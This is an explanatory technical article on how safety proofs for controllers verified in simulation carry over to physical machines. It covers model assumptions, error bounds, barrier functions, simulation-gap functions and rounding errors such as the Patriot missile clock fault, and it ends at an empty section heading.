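# Sim-to-Real Transfer of Safety Guarantees for Controllers Verified in Simulation

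## What a guarantee about a model says about a machine

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of developing a control program in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers work this way because simulated crashes hurt nobody and testing in simulation costs little. For some programs, they also prove mathematically that the simulated machine can never do certain dangerous things. The proof concerns the equations inside the simulation. Whether the physical machine is also safe depends on how closely it follows those equations, which the proof cannot show.

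People already rely on proofs of this kind. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the applications verified with one theorem prover, KeYmaera X. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on the same step at a much larger scale, because they would check an AI system's plans against a formal model of the world before letting it act.

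### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car drives straight at an obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and must stop before reaching it. The **controller**, which machine-learning researchers usually call a policy, is the program that reads the car's sensors and operates the brake. The **plant** is the system being controlled, here the car with its brakes and tyres on a particular road. The two run in a **closed loop** because a brake command changes the car's speed, which changes the next measurement, which changes the next command.

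To prove anything, an engineer needs a **model**, a set of equations that represent the plant and its surroundings. A minimal model tracks the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Together these form the **state**, which is enough to predict what happens next in the model. While the brake is on, d shrinks at rate v, and v shrinks at a constant rate b. Suppose the engineer sets b to 8 m/s², the deceleration of a hard stop on dry asphalt. The **safety specification**, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable, is that d never falls below zero.

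The controller brakes fully once d has fallen to v²/(2b). This is enough because the margin d − v²/(2b), the distance left when the car has stopped, stays constant during braking. Both terms fall at rate v, since the rate of change of the second is v·(−b)/b = −v. If the margin is at least zero when braking begins, the car therefore stops with d at least zero. From 10 m/s, the car stops in 100/16 = 6.25 m.

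On ice, suppose the car can brake at only 3 m/s², so it needs 100/6 = 16.7 m to stop. The controller still waits until the obstacle is 6.25 m away, because its programmer built in a braking rate of 8 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at 7.9 m/s, having lost about a fifth of its speed. The proof is correct, but one step uses the number 8, and with 3 there instead, the margin shrinks at five eighths of the car's speed. Even 3 m/s² is optimistic for ice. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) uses 0.05 to 0.1 g for its most slippery category (g is the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 m/s²), at which the same car would need between 51 and 102 m.

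An engineer who does not know b can instead compute every state the car could reach. Say b is constant but could be anything from 3 to 8. One second after braking starts, the car has covered between 6 and 8.5 m and is moving at between 2 and 7 m/s. The states it could be in form the **reachable set** at one second. Verifying safety then means showing that the reachable set R(t) never overlaps the set of unsafe states B(t), which Liu (2024), in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, writes as R(t) ∩ B(t) = ∅ for all times t. For the car with unknown b, the check succeeds only if braking starts at least 16.7 m away.

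### The conditional form

For this result to carry over to a real car, Liu requires the model's reachable set to contain every state the real system can reach. Any state shown to be unreachable in the model is then unreachable for the car too. Every guarantee of this kind is therefore conditional: the specification holds if the plant behaves as the model allows.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the conditional into symbols:

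(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". Ĝ is the guarantee about the model m, together with any data x used in the design. G is the guarantee about a real system w in its environment e, and A is the assumption that connects the two pairs. For the car, Ĝ is the short proof above, G is the statement that this car will not hit this obstacle, and A includes the claim that the brakes and the road will deliver 8 m/s². The proof establishes Ĝ but not A, which is a factual claim about one car and one road on one day. Neither further work on the equations nor perfect software will establish A. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that provably correct code still depends on the model's assumptions about the physical surroundings and the effects of actuators, the parts that carry out commands.

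Platzer gives the example of a KeYmaera X file containing a safety proof for a bouncing ball. Renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" leaves the proof valid but makes no car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. That false assumption is harmless here because the theorem is that the ball never rises above the height from which it was dropped, which is also true of a ball that loses speed at every bounce. A false assumption therefore removes the reason for ruling out an accident, but does not make one certain.

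### Where the "if" can fail

The model's equations can be wrong. The car model assumes that the brakes act instantly. A half-second delay at 10 m/s adds 5 m to the stopping distance, nearly doubling it, and no value of b in the original equations can represent that delay. Published formulas have similar gaps. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules meant to make self-driving cars provably safe, includes a formula for the minimum distance to the car in front. Koopman and colleagues found that it compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the car behind has much better brakes, the formula can accept a distance at which the cars would collide while braking, because the rear car's calculated stopping point is still behind the front car's.

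An engineer can also mistakenly build a model that assumes the accident cannot happen. In differential dynamic logic, the language behind KeYmaera X, an engineer can attach a condition to a motion, and the logic excludes any movement that would break it. Platzer's ball model requires the height to stay at or above zero, which is reasonable because the ground is solid. Adding "d stays at or above zero" to the car model in the same way makes every controller provably safe, including one that never brakes. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) covers modelling errors that leave a verified system with less assurance than its designers think it has.

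A model can have the right equations but a wrong parameter, as with the ice. Measuring the parameter helps only for the conditions in which it was measured. *Test av åretruntdäck* (Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues, 2023), a Swedish study, reports braking tests of 14 kinds of all-season tyre. On ice, the tyres needed about 25–50% more distance to brake than a Nordic winter tyre. On packed snow, the models approved for winter use needed about 10–30% more. Good grip on snow did not predict good grip on ice, and among the European winter tyres in the same test, the best on snow was the worst on ice. An engineer who fitted b on a snowy track would therefore have to guess how to adjust it for ice.

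**Unmodelled surroundings.** The obstacle in the example doesn't move, but real obstacles include pedestrians and, as Koopman and colleagues point out, cars that slide backwards down icy hills. According to *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the usual verification techniques assume that the designer knows in advance how every other agent makes its decisions. Nobody knows this about traffic, but designers can state an **operating domain**, the conditions under which they intend the system to run, and limit the guarantee to it.

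The proof uses the true distance d, but the controller has only a sensor's measurement of it. If the sensor reads one metre too long, the car brakes one metre too late and reaches the obstacle still moving at 4 m/s, even on dry asphalt with perfect brakes. Engineers often leave the assumption of accurate measurement unwritten. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and monitoring and labelled each by type. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%. Part of the difference comes from the labelling, since perception is sometimes included in a larger abstract model, but the share is low even where a guarantee clearly depends on measurement quality. One of the surveyed papers states its assumption about measurements properly: the safety proof holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements go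 missing.

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but processors round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, the common 64-bit number format, with downward rounding. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. For the braking rule, an error of this sort is far smaller than a grain of sand. Such errors matter more for neural networks, which add many numbers in an order that can differ between computers.

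An assumption can be true during testing and false later. Tyres wear down, and brakes fade as they heat up. Grip can even change during a stop. If the car brakes on dry asphalt for 3 m and then runs onto ice, it needs 11.7 m in all to stop, even though a grip measurement taken when braking began would have been correct. Koopman and colleagues mention sudden icing and a real incident in which a lorry spilled a load of slime eels.

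### The price of assuming the worst

Putting a pessimistic number into the proof is the obvious repair, but it can make a car safe and too cautious for anyone to want. Koopman and colleagues calculated the provably safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), one behind the other. The front car may brake at up to 1 g. The rear car takes half a second to respond and may still be accelerating during that time. If it can count on at least 0.6 g of braking, the gap is about 40 m. If it can count on only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m, and a car designed around that assumption would keep this distance even on a dry summer road.

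They propose dividing the operating domain into small pieces, such as flat dry pavement or steep icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The car then estimates which piece it is in. They concede that this can look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, and to some extent it is. But the remaining question, whether the current grip is within the bounds for that piece, is much narrower and therefore easier to check. If the car picks the wrong piece, the proof for that piece does not guarantee safety.

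### Proofs, statistical bounds and test results

Engineers and companies use the word "guarantee" for quite different kinds of claims. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, sorts the evidence into formal, statistical and empirical.

A proof covers every case in the model, but only those cases. For the car, it covers all of the infinitely many combinations of starting speed and distance from which the controller can still brake in time.

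A statistical bound allows exceptions but limits how common they are. For example, the chance of a collision on a new drive might be at most 1%, at 95% confidence. The 1% limits the **violation probability**, the chance that a new random case breaks the specification. The 95% is the **confidence level**, the chance, over the random collection of data, that the bound holds. Such a bound can be calculated without knowing the friction. It usually requires new drives to come from the same distribution as the drives in the data, so July data are weak evidence for a claim about January.

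A tested performance figure records what happened in particular trials. The pass mark for automatic emergency braking in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* works this way. Most new light vehicles sold in the United States will have to meet it from September 2029. In one test, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at between 10 and 80 km/h and must stop without touching it. The road surface is dry, with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, and the air is between 0 and 40 °C. There is no rain or fog, the sensors are clean, and the car has its original tyres. A pass is good evidence about braking on warm, dry roads. The list of conditions is also useful because it states much of what was left implicit in the braking proof.

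A test can also expose a false assumption behind a formal design. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) tests a controller for a small wheeled robot from earlier work. The controller's design allowed for a difference between the mathematical model and a more detailed simulator, but assumed that this difference had no randomness. In 1,000 runs from the same starting position in a simulator with random variation, 44 ended in a collision. The collisions show that the assumption mattered, but the 4.4% rate applies only to that simulator and starting position. The test involved no hardware, so it gives no failure rate for the physical robot.

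A hundred test stops on a particular road may be better evidence that a particular car will stop there than a theorem with an unchecked friction value. The theorem becomes stronger evidence once someone has good grounds for the value. Engineers look for such grounds in several ways. They derive limits on a model's error and include them in the proof, or compute the limits with software that accounts for its own rounding. They compare recordings of the machine with the model's predictions, sample random scenarios, and run simulation-trained controllers on hardware. Some systems check their assumptions while they operate and switch to a simpler fallback controller when a check fails. Accident investigations identify cases where a certified system met conditions that its designers had not allowed for. Standards bodies have specified what simulation evidence of safety they will accept.

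## Bounding the model's error and carrying the bound into the proof

On ice, with simulation steps of 0.1 s, the model car's speed falls by 0.8 m/s per step and the real car's by 0.3 m/s, so the model is wrong by 0.5 m/s at every step. An upper limit on this error is called the **disturbance bound**, written w. An engineer who knows w can use it in the proof without knowing whether ice, worn brakes or a wet road caused the error. The proof then covers every plant that stays within w of the model at each step.

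The mathematics of using w is well established, but finding a well-justified value for w is much harder.

### How a small error per step adds up

Let F(x) be the model's next state from state x, with the controller running, and G(x) the plant's next state. Suppose that after some steps the plant is at x and the model is at y, a distance e apart. One step later they are at G(x) and F(y). The way to compare these is to go through F(x), the model's prediction from the plant's own position:

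distance from G(x) to F(y) ≤ distance from G(x) to F(x) + distance from F(x) to F(y)

The distance from G(x) to F(x) is the model's error in one step, which is at most w. The distance from F(x) to F(y) depends on whether the model pulls nearby states together or pushes them apart. The **Lipschitz constant** L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, so this distance is at most L·e. The new gap is therefore at most w + L·e. If plant and model start together, the gap after k steps is at most

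w(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = w(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply kw when L is exactly 1.

If w = 0.01 m, L = 1.05 and k = 100, then L^k is about 131.5 and the bound is about 26 m. With the same w and k, the bound is 1 m when L = 1. When L = 0.9, the sum in brackets never exceeds 10, so the gap stays within 0.1 m however long the system runs.

The controller often determines which of these cases applies. Suppose a plant follows x⁺ = 1.05x + u, where x is its position, x⁺ the next position and u the command. If two copies of the plant receive the same fixed list of commands, the difference between their positions grows by 5% per step, because each command moves both copies equally. If a controller instead measures the position and commands u = −0.15x, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.9x and the difference shrinks by 10% per step. For the same w, this feedback reduces the bound after 100 steps from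 26 m to less than 10 cm.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound that also covers random plants and lets L be the constant of the model or of the plant, whichever is smaller. An engineer can calculate the model's constant from its equations, but w must then hold at every state the plant visits. With the plant's constant, w only has to hold along the simulated path, but the engineer must know how strongly the plant amplifies differences between states. The bound is tight for linear systems. If the model is x⁺ = 1.05x and the plant is x⁺ = 1.05x + 0.01, and both start at zero, they are 26 m apart after 100 steps, which equals the bound.

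Some systems have no usable L. If two bouncing balls are a millimetre apart, and one hits the floor just before the end of a step and the other just after, the step ends with one moving up and the other down. Bringing the balls closer together does not reduce this difference in velocity. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, a study of learned simulators, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) call L > 1 "the norm rather than the exception" for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects.

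Their measurements also show how far real errors can fall below the worst case. MoSim, a learned simulator, predicts a running robot's motion one step at a time. With commands from a trained controller, its mean squared error rose from 0.28 after one step to 11.0 after 100, and by step 200 the calculation had broken down. With random commands, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.32 over 100 steps and then stopped growing. Neither result can serve as w, because a safety proof needs the largest error and these are averages over test cases.

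### Keeping the state inside a safe set

When L is above 1, a proof that tracks the gap between simulation and plant soon becomes useless. Engineers can instead choose a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and prove that no single step leads out of it.

A **barrier function** describes such a set. It assigns a number h(x) to each state x, with h(x) ≤ 0 inside the set and h(x) > 0 outside. If the model is perfect, the proof must show only that every step from a state with h ≤ 0 ends at a state with h ≤ 0. If the model is imperfect, its next state must satisfy h ≤ −L_h·w, where L_h is the most that h can change per unit of distance. The plant's next state is within w of the model's, so its h is at most zero. The errors do not accumulate, because the argument starts from the plant's actual state at each step. Control engineers call a set with this property robustly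 invariant.

The margin makes the safe set smaller. In the plant x⁺ = 1.05x + u, suppose the actuator can move the position by at most 0.1 m per step. With a perfect model, the controller can keep the plant within 2 m of the centre, because 1.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 2. With w = 0.01 m, it can only guarantee 1.8 m, because 1.05 × 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.8. At w = 0.1 m, the error can cancel the actuator's largest correction, and no safe set remains.

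Suppose the engineer proved the 1.8 m set but the true error can reach 0.02 m per step, one centimetre more than the proof assumed. From 1.8 m, a steady push of that size moves the plant to 1.81 m in one step despite full correction, and past 2 m on the fifteenth step. The actuator cannot bring the plant back from beyond 2 m, even if the push stops.

Failure to find a barrier function does not show that a plant is unsafe. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that, for nonlinear systems, such a failure usually permits no conclusion either way. A safe invariant set may exist but have a shape that the engineer's chosen family of functions cannot describe.

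### Matching one system's moves with another's

A barrier function concerns one specification. Engineers sometimes want to transfer any controller that works in simulation, whatever its purpose, and for this they use an **approximate simulation relation**. This is a list of pairs, each consisting of a simulated state and a plant state that count as matching. Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, set out the conditions:

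- Every simulated starting state has a matching plant starting state.
- Matching states have outputs, such as positions, that differ by at most ε.
- From any matching pair, whatever command the simulated system receives, some plant command leads to another matching pair.

If all of this is true, the plant can stay within ε of any simulated run forever. A controller that keeps the simulated system more than ε away from every obstacle therefore keeps the plant clear of them too.

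For example, let the simulated system be a cart that moves exactly as commanded, x̂⁺ = x̂ + û. The plant is x⁺ = 1.05x + u, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01 m. Let the plant's command be u = û − 0.05x − 0.1(x − x̂). The term −0.05x cancels the plant's outward drift, and −0.1(x − x̂) pulls the plant towards the simulated cart. At each step, the difference between the two positions shrinks to 0.9 of its size, and the error then adds at most 0.01 m. If the difference starts at or below 0.1 m, it never exceeds 0.1 m, so ε = 0.1 m. This works only while the actuator can deliver u.

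To find such a relation for a larger system, engineers look for a function of both states that is at least as large as the distance between the outputs and doesn't increase as the systems move together. *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) states that all pairs of states for which this function is at most ε form a relation of precision ε. In the cart example, the function is the distance between the two positions, and ε cannot be smaller than 0.1 m because of the unknown error.

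*S³* (2026) defines separate measures for how well the plant matches the model and how well the model matches the plant. Transferring a controller requires the plant to be able to match everything the simulated system does. Transferring a finished safety proof requires the model to be able to match everything the plant does, because the proof does not cover plant behaviours that have no counterpart in the model. Engineers use conformance testing to look for such behaviours in recordings of the machine.

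Nadali and colleagues train neural networks to represent both the relation and the rule that converts commands. Their conditions for a valid result use Lipschitz constants of both systems. They assume these constants are known and suggest estimating them from samples when they are not, so the guarantee again depends on numbers that must be obtained from the systems.

### Estimating the error from measurements

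Suppose an engineer knows that a plant follows x⁺ = ax + u + noise and that the noise is never larger than 0.1 in magnitude, but does not know a. With u = 0, the engineer starts the plant at x = 1 and observes 0.85 one step later. The noise may have added or removed up to 0.1, so a is between 0.75 and 0.95. Starting from x = 2, again with u = 0, the engineer observes 1.76. Now 2a is between 1.66 and 1.86, so a is between 0.83 and 0.93. This range lies inside the first, so it becomes the new bound on a.

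This method, called **set-membership identification**, keeps every value that the data and the noise bound allow. Two measurements are enough for a small proof. From any position between −2 and 2, the next position is at most 0.93 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.96 in size when u = 0, so the plant stays in that interval as long as u remains 0. Within the interval, a model with a = 0.88 has an error w of at most 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.2 in size per step.

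Least squares instead picks the single value that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible in total, here â = 0.874. If the engineer fixes the starting positions xᵢ in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|â − a| ≤ σ √(2 ln(2/δ) / Σxᵢ²).

σ limits the spread of the noise. Noise that averages zero and stays between −0.1 and 0.1 satisfies the formula with σ = 0.1. At 95% confidence, the two measurements give 0.874 ± 0.12, a wider range than before. If the engineer repeats each measurement 100 times, the margin falls to about 0.012. The set-membership range shrinks further only when the noise happens to come close to its extremes. If the data come from one continuous run, each position depends on earlier noise, and the formula needs an additional logarithmic term.

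The least-squares margin holds only if the noise is independent from one trial to the next and averages zero. If the floor slopes slightly and adds 0.05 to every step, the estimate will be off by 0.03 on average, more than the calculated margin of 0.012, no matter how many trials the engineer runs. The set-membership range would still contain the true a, as long as the slope's effect and the noise together stay within 0.1.

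Both methods also assume that the plant has the form ax + u. According to Samari and colleagues, methods for fitting linear models are well established, but those for nonlinear systems have notable limitations, and the remaining mismatch between model and plant is hard to quantify.

When no formula with a few unknown numbers will do, engineers can estimate the model's error as a whole curve. Gaussian-process regression gives a best guess m(x) for the error at each state and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near measurements and larger elsewhere. In one standard theorem, the true error lies within β·s(x) of m(x) at every state simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

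β = M + R √(2(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R limits the noise, and I is the most that the given number of measurements could reveal about the curve. M is a bound on the true error curve's RKHS norm, which measures how large and wiggly the curve is relative to a kernel, a similarity function chosen by the engineer. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) mentions the need to assume such a bound as a limitation of Gaussian-process methods. With no noise, β equals M, so an engineer who guesses a fifth of the right M gets a band a fifth as wide as the theorem requires.

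An engineer can also bound the error without probabilities by using a Lipschitz constant for the error itself. If the model's error is exactly 0.02 at x = 1 and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of x, then at x = 1.5 it is between −0.03 and 0.07. Each measurement gives a range like this for every other state, and the engineer uses the overlap of the ranges at each state as the bound.

### Assumptions that the data can contradict but not confirm

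Each of these calculations starts from a noise bound, spread, norm or smoothness constant that the engineer supplies, and the same measurements cannot show that this number is right. In the set-membership example, a could really be 0.98 and the noise could reach 0.2. The two measurements also fit this plant, with noise of −0.13 and −0.20, but it can go from 2 to 0.98 × 2 + 0.2 = 2.16, outside the interval that the engineer proved safe. The engineer would have had no warning, because [0.83, 0.93] is an ordinary result. A third measurement could have exposed the mistake. If the plant had gone from 1 to 1.10, a would have to be at least 1.0 under the assumed noise bound. No value would then fit all three measurements, so the engineer would know that some assumption was false.

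*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a theorem about smoothness. The theorem assumes a fixed list of commands, a data set of single steps, and a planned path that passes through a region with no measurements. Given any plant that fits the data, we can make two copies and add a smooth bump to their behaviour inside that region, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Both copies still fit the data exactly, but they separate when they reach the bump, and a taller bump separates them further. A method that covers every plant consistent with the data must therefore refuse to certify the plan or give an unbounded error range. A limit on smoothness also limits the height of the bump, but later steps can still amplify the separation, just as they amplify w.

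They then tested several methods on plans that entered regions without data. One method fitted a single error bound to all the measurements and applied it everywhere. For a simple point mass, it certified every such plan, although none of the actual paths stayed inside the predicted range and half the plans were unsafe. In a six-variable car model, increasing the data from 25 to 400 measurements reduced the share of paths that stayed inside the range from 42% to under 5%. The extra measurements all came from the same corridor, so they narrowed the bound without adding information about the regions the plans entered.

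Their own method, ForeReach, requires a Lipschitz constant for the model's error and first checks whether any two measurements contradict it. It certified none of the plans in regions without data and, with 400 measurements, certified 98% of the safe plans in the corridor. They also tested a constant about 32 times too small. The check found no contradiction, and in the test without measurement noise ForeReach certified a plan that hit the obstacle. When they halved the constant again, the check detected the mistake in only 9 of 140 test conditions.

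Many researchers accept this assumption more readily. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) calls a known Lipschitz constant "a reasonable assumption" because many methods exist for estimating one from data. But without noise, the slope between two measured points cannot exceed the steepest slope of the true function, so the largest slope in the data gives a lower bound on the constant, not the upper bound that a safety proof needs. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) acknowledges that such an estimate converges to the true constant only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and that finite data typically gives a confidence bound.

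When measurements are noisy, the estimate of the Lipschitz constant also depends on the assumed noise bound. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) subtracts twice this bound from the difference between two measurements before calculating the slope. Suppose that two measurements, taken from exactly known starting states one unit apart, differ by 0.3. A noise bound of 0.05 gives a slope of 0.2, while a bound of 0.15 gives zero. An engineer who assumes more noise to be careful will therefore estimate a smoother plant, which is a less cautious estimate.

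Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, treat the constant as a statistical estimate. They use the largest slopes in samples to estimate an upper bound on the slope that holds with a stated probability, and plan only where the resulting error bound lets feedback keep the system close to the plan. They demonstrate the method on models of a quadrotor and a robot arm, where a planner that ignored the error bound could become unsafe. Stating the probability makes the guarantee more honest, but samples can still miss a small region where behaviour changes abruptly, such as the edge of an ice patch.

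Huang and colleagues want the constant to come from a source other than the transition data, such as known equations whose parameters lie within known limits. A manufacturer may know that a robot weighs between 20 and 22 kg and that its motor cannot exceed a certain torque. These are still factual claims that wear can later make false, but someone can check them without exploring every state. The placement of measurements also matters more than their number. When Huang and colleagues kept the number of measurements at 400 but placed them along the routes of a learned controller's plans, the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified rose from 70% to 97%.

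### Simulation-gap functions

Sangeerth, Jagtap and their co-authors combine these pieces in a complete design. They start with a simple mathematical model and a detailed physics simulator, and look for a **simulation-gap function** γ(x, u), which bounds the difference between the two after one step from state x with command u. This disturbance bound can vary with the state and command. They then design a controller for the simple model that should tolerate any error up to γ.

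The 2024 paper calculates γ by covering the set of states with small overlapping balls of radius r. It runs the model and the simulator for one step from the centre of each ball, with each available command, and records the difference. An optimisation program then fits the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies on or above all the recorded differences.

So far, the fitted function bounds the true difference only at the centres. Every state is within r of some centre, and over that distance the true difference can change by at most L₁r and the fitted function by at most L₂r, where L₁ and L₂ are their Lipschitz constants. Adding (L₁ + L₂)r to the fitted function therefore gives a bound that holds at every state.

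In the paper's pendulum example, with radius r = 0.0056, the fitted limit on the velocity error is at most 0.0245 rad/s per step. (The paper gives the radius as 0.0022, but its printed functions match 0.0056.) The Lipschitz constants add up to about 7.4, so the allowance for unsampled states is 0.041 rad/s and the total bound is 0.066 rad/s. Nearly two thirds of the bound comes from the smoothness assumption. The paper describes the result as having "100% correctness guarantees", but the Lipschitz constants are estimated from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

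Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the polynomial with a neural network, so nobody has to guess the right form in advance. For a small wheeled robot that can drive sideways, the fitted gap was at most 0.11 m per step. The network's Lipschitz constant of 10 alone added another 0.17 m. Collecting the data and fitting the function took about a day and a half for a model with only two state variables. Samari and colleagues note that the number of samples these grid-based methods need grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 states for two variables and a trillion for six.

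In all three papers, controllers designed without a suitable gap function failed in the simulator, and those redesigned with one succeeded. In 2024, a controller based on the plain model drove a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, into an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function reached its target. For the pendulum, adding the margin shrank the region in which the controller could keep it safe. The 2026 version by Sangeerth and colleagues accounts for randomness in the simulator, which had made the 2024 controller collide in some runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting position.

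These results support adding a margin, but they do not confirm the formal guarantee, and the printed bounds are hard to reconcile with it. The Turtlebot moves at up to 1 m/s in steps of 0.01 s, so it covers at most 1 cm per step. The 2024 gap function allows about 6 cm of position error per step, and the 2026 one about 11 cm. No controller could withstand every error of that size, because the errors could push the robot into an obstacle faster than it could drive away. The pendulum has the same problem, since its printed bound allows an angle error of about 0.0075 rad per step, while the fastest permitted swing changes the angle by only 0.0025 rad. The controllers' success must therefore depend on something other than the printed worst case, and the papers omit the implementation details needed to identify it.

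The 2026 paper gives its guarantee as a probability, 95.95% for the Turtlebot and 93.8% for the pendulum. These figures come from running the simulator repeatedly from each sampled state, 1,000 times in the Turtlebot study, and applying Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can be far from the true mean. The guarantee concerns the average path, which can run down the middle of a corridor while individual runs hit the walls on both sides. The inequality also applies to each pair of state and command separately. If each pair has up to a 4% chance of a wrong bound, up to 40 of the 1,000 pairs that a robot meets in ten seconds could have wrong bounds on average. Chebyshev's inequality usually overstates the chance of error, so the real number is probably much lower, but 95.95% is not a proven probability that a run will be safe.

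The largest omission is the physical machine. In all three papers, the authors substitute a detailed simulator for the real system and assume that the two closely match. If they differ by at most ρ per step, the controller must tolerate γ + ρ, and nobody has measured ρ. If the real robot's wheels slip on a dusty floor and the simulator's do not, γ does not account for the slip, however finely the authors divide the states.

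Measuring ρ in the same way would be slow even for the pendulum. At the stated radius of 0.0022, a square grid has about 41,000 starting states, and with 25 possible torques the experimenter would need about a million one-step trials, each from a precise angle and speed. At ten seconds per trial, they would take about four months without a break. A simulator can start from any state, and the 2024 pendulum calculation took 1.9 hours.

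The covering argument also requires the next state to depend only on x and u. A real motor's response can also depend on its temperature and battery charge, so two trials from the same angle and speed can end differently. The engineer would have to add these variables to the grid, which multiplies the number of trials, or include their effect in the noise bound. Both the 2025 and 2026 papers leave the extension to real-world data for future work.

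## Rounding and discretisation errors in simulation-based proofs

The error bounds so far compare the plant with the exact value of F(x), the model's next state, which can't be calculated for most physical models. These models are differential equations, which give the rate of change at every instant but not the state a tenth of a second later. A simulator estimates that state by taking small steps in time, and it rounds numbers along the way. Its output can therefore differ from the exact solution of its equations, even if those equations describe the machine accurately.

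### Why an ordinary simulation run proves nothing

Suppose the position x of an unstable system follows ẋ = x and starts at x = 1. Forward Euler, the simplest simulation method, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. With steps of 0.1 s, it multiplies x by 1.1 each time and reaches 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 after one second, while the exact solution reaches e ≈ 2.72. If there is a wall at x = 2.65, the simulation shows no collision in that second, but the exact solution hits the wall.

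Shorter time steps reduce the error, but an ordinary simulation run doesn't bound the error that remains. It also covers only one starting state and records positions only at the end of each step. With steps of 0.1 s, the front of a car at 10 m/s moves a metre at a time and can pass through a 30 cm post without overlapping it at any recorded position.

A simulated crash doesn't prove that the system can crash. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare verification tools for systems with neural-network controllers. One of the tools, CORA, first simulates random runs to look for violations. If it finds one, it rechecks that run by computing reachable sets because "simulations are not sound". A method is **sound** if everything it proves is true.

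Engineers can avoid the differential equation by using the discrete-time version as the model. Sasaki and colleagues use forward Euler for the discrete-time versions of their test problems. A proof that the Euler system stays below 2.65 for one second would be correct for that system, but to apply it to the continuous system, an engineer would have to add the stepping error to the disturbance bound w.

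Rounding errors are usually much smaller, but they can build up. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time. It counted tenths of a second as a whole number and converted the count to seconds in 24-bit registers.

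The number 0.1 has no finite binary form. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that cutting it off after 23 binary places makes it too small by about one part in 2²⁰, or 0.0001%. Each 0.1 s tick therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. The Patriot battery had been running for over 100 hours, and the error after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, is 0.3433 s.

GAO's table lists the same 0.3433 s error and a 687 m shift in the area where the radar looked for the missile, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. At the 3,750 mph that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere in the report, the shift would be about 575 m. Both shifts are several times the 137 m at which GAO's table puts the target outside the search area.

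The truncation alone does not explain the failure, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. When both clock readings are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. But Skeel found that programmers adapting the software to fast missiles had added a more accurate conversion and used it in only some of the places that needed it. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full 0.34 s error.

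### Interval arithmetic

Ramon E. Moore introduced interval analysis to bound rounding errors (Menezes, 2024, *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers*). A program that uses it stores a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. To add [a, b] and [c, d], it calculates [a + c, b + d]. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc and bd as the new bounds. After each operation, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up (outward rounding), so the interval always contains the exact result.

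In interval arithmetic with two decimal places, 1/3 becomes [0.33, 0.34]. Multiplying by 3 gives [0.99, 1.02], which contains the correct answer, 1. Ordinary rounding gives 0.99, with no indication of the error. For the Patriot's clock, the 23-place binary numbers on either side of 0.1 are 2⁻²³ apart. Over 3.6 million ticks, that gap grows to 0.43 s, wide enough to show that the clock could not support tracking after 100 hours.

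### Enclosing a continuous motion over one step

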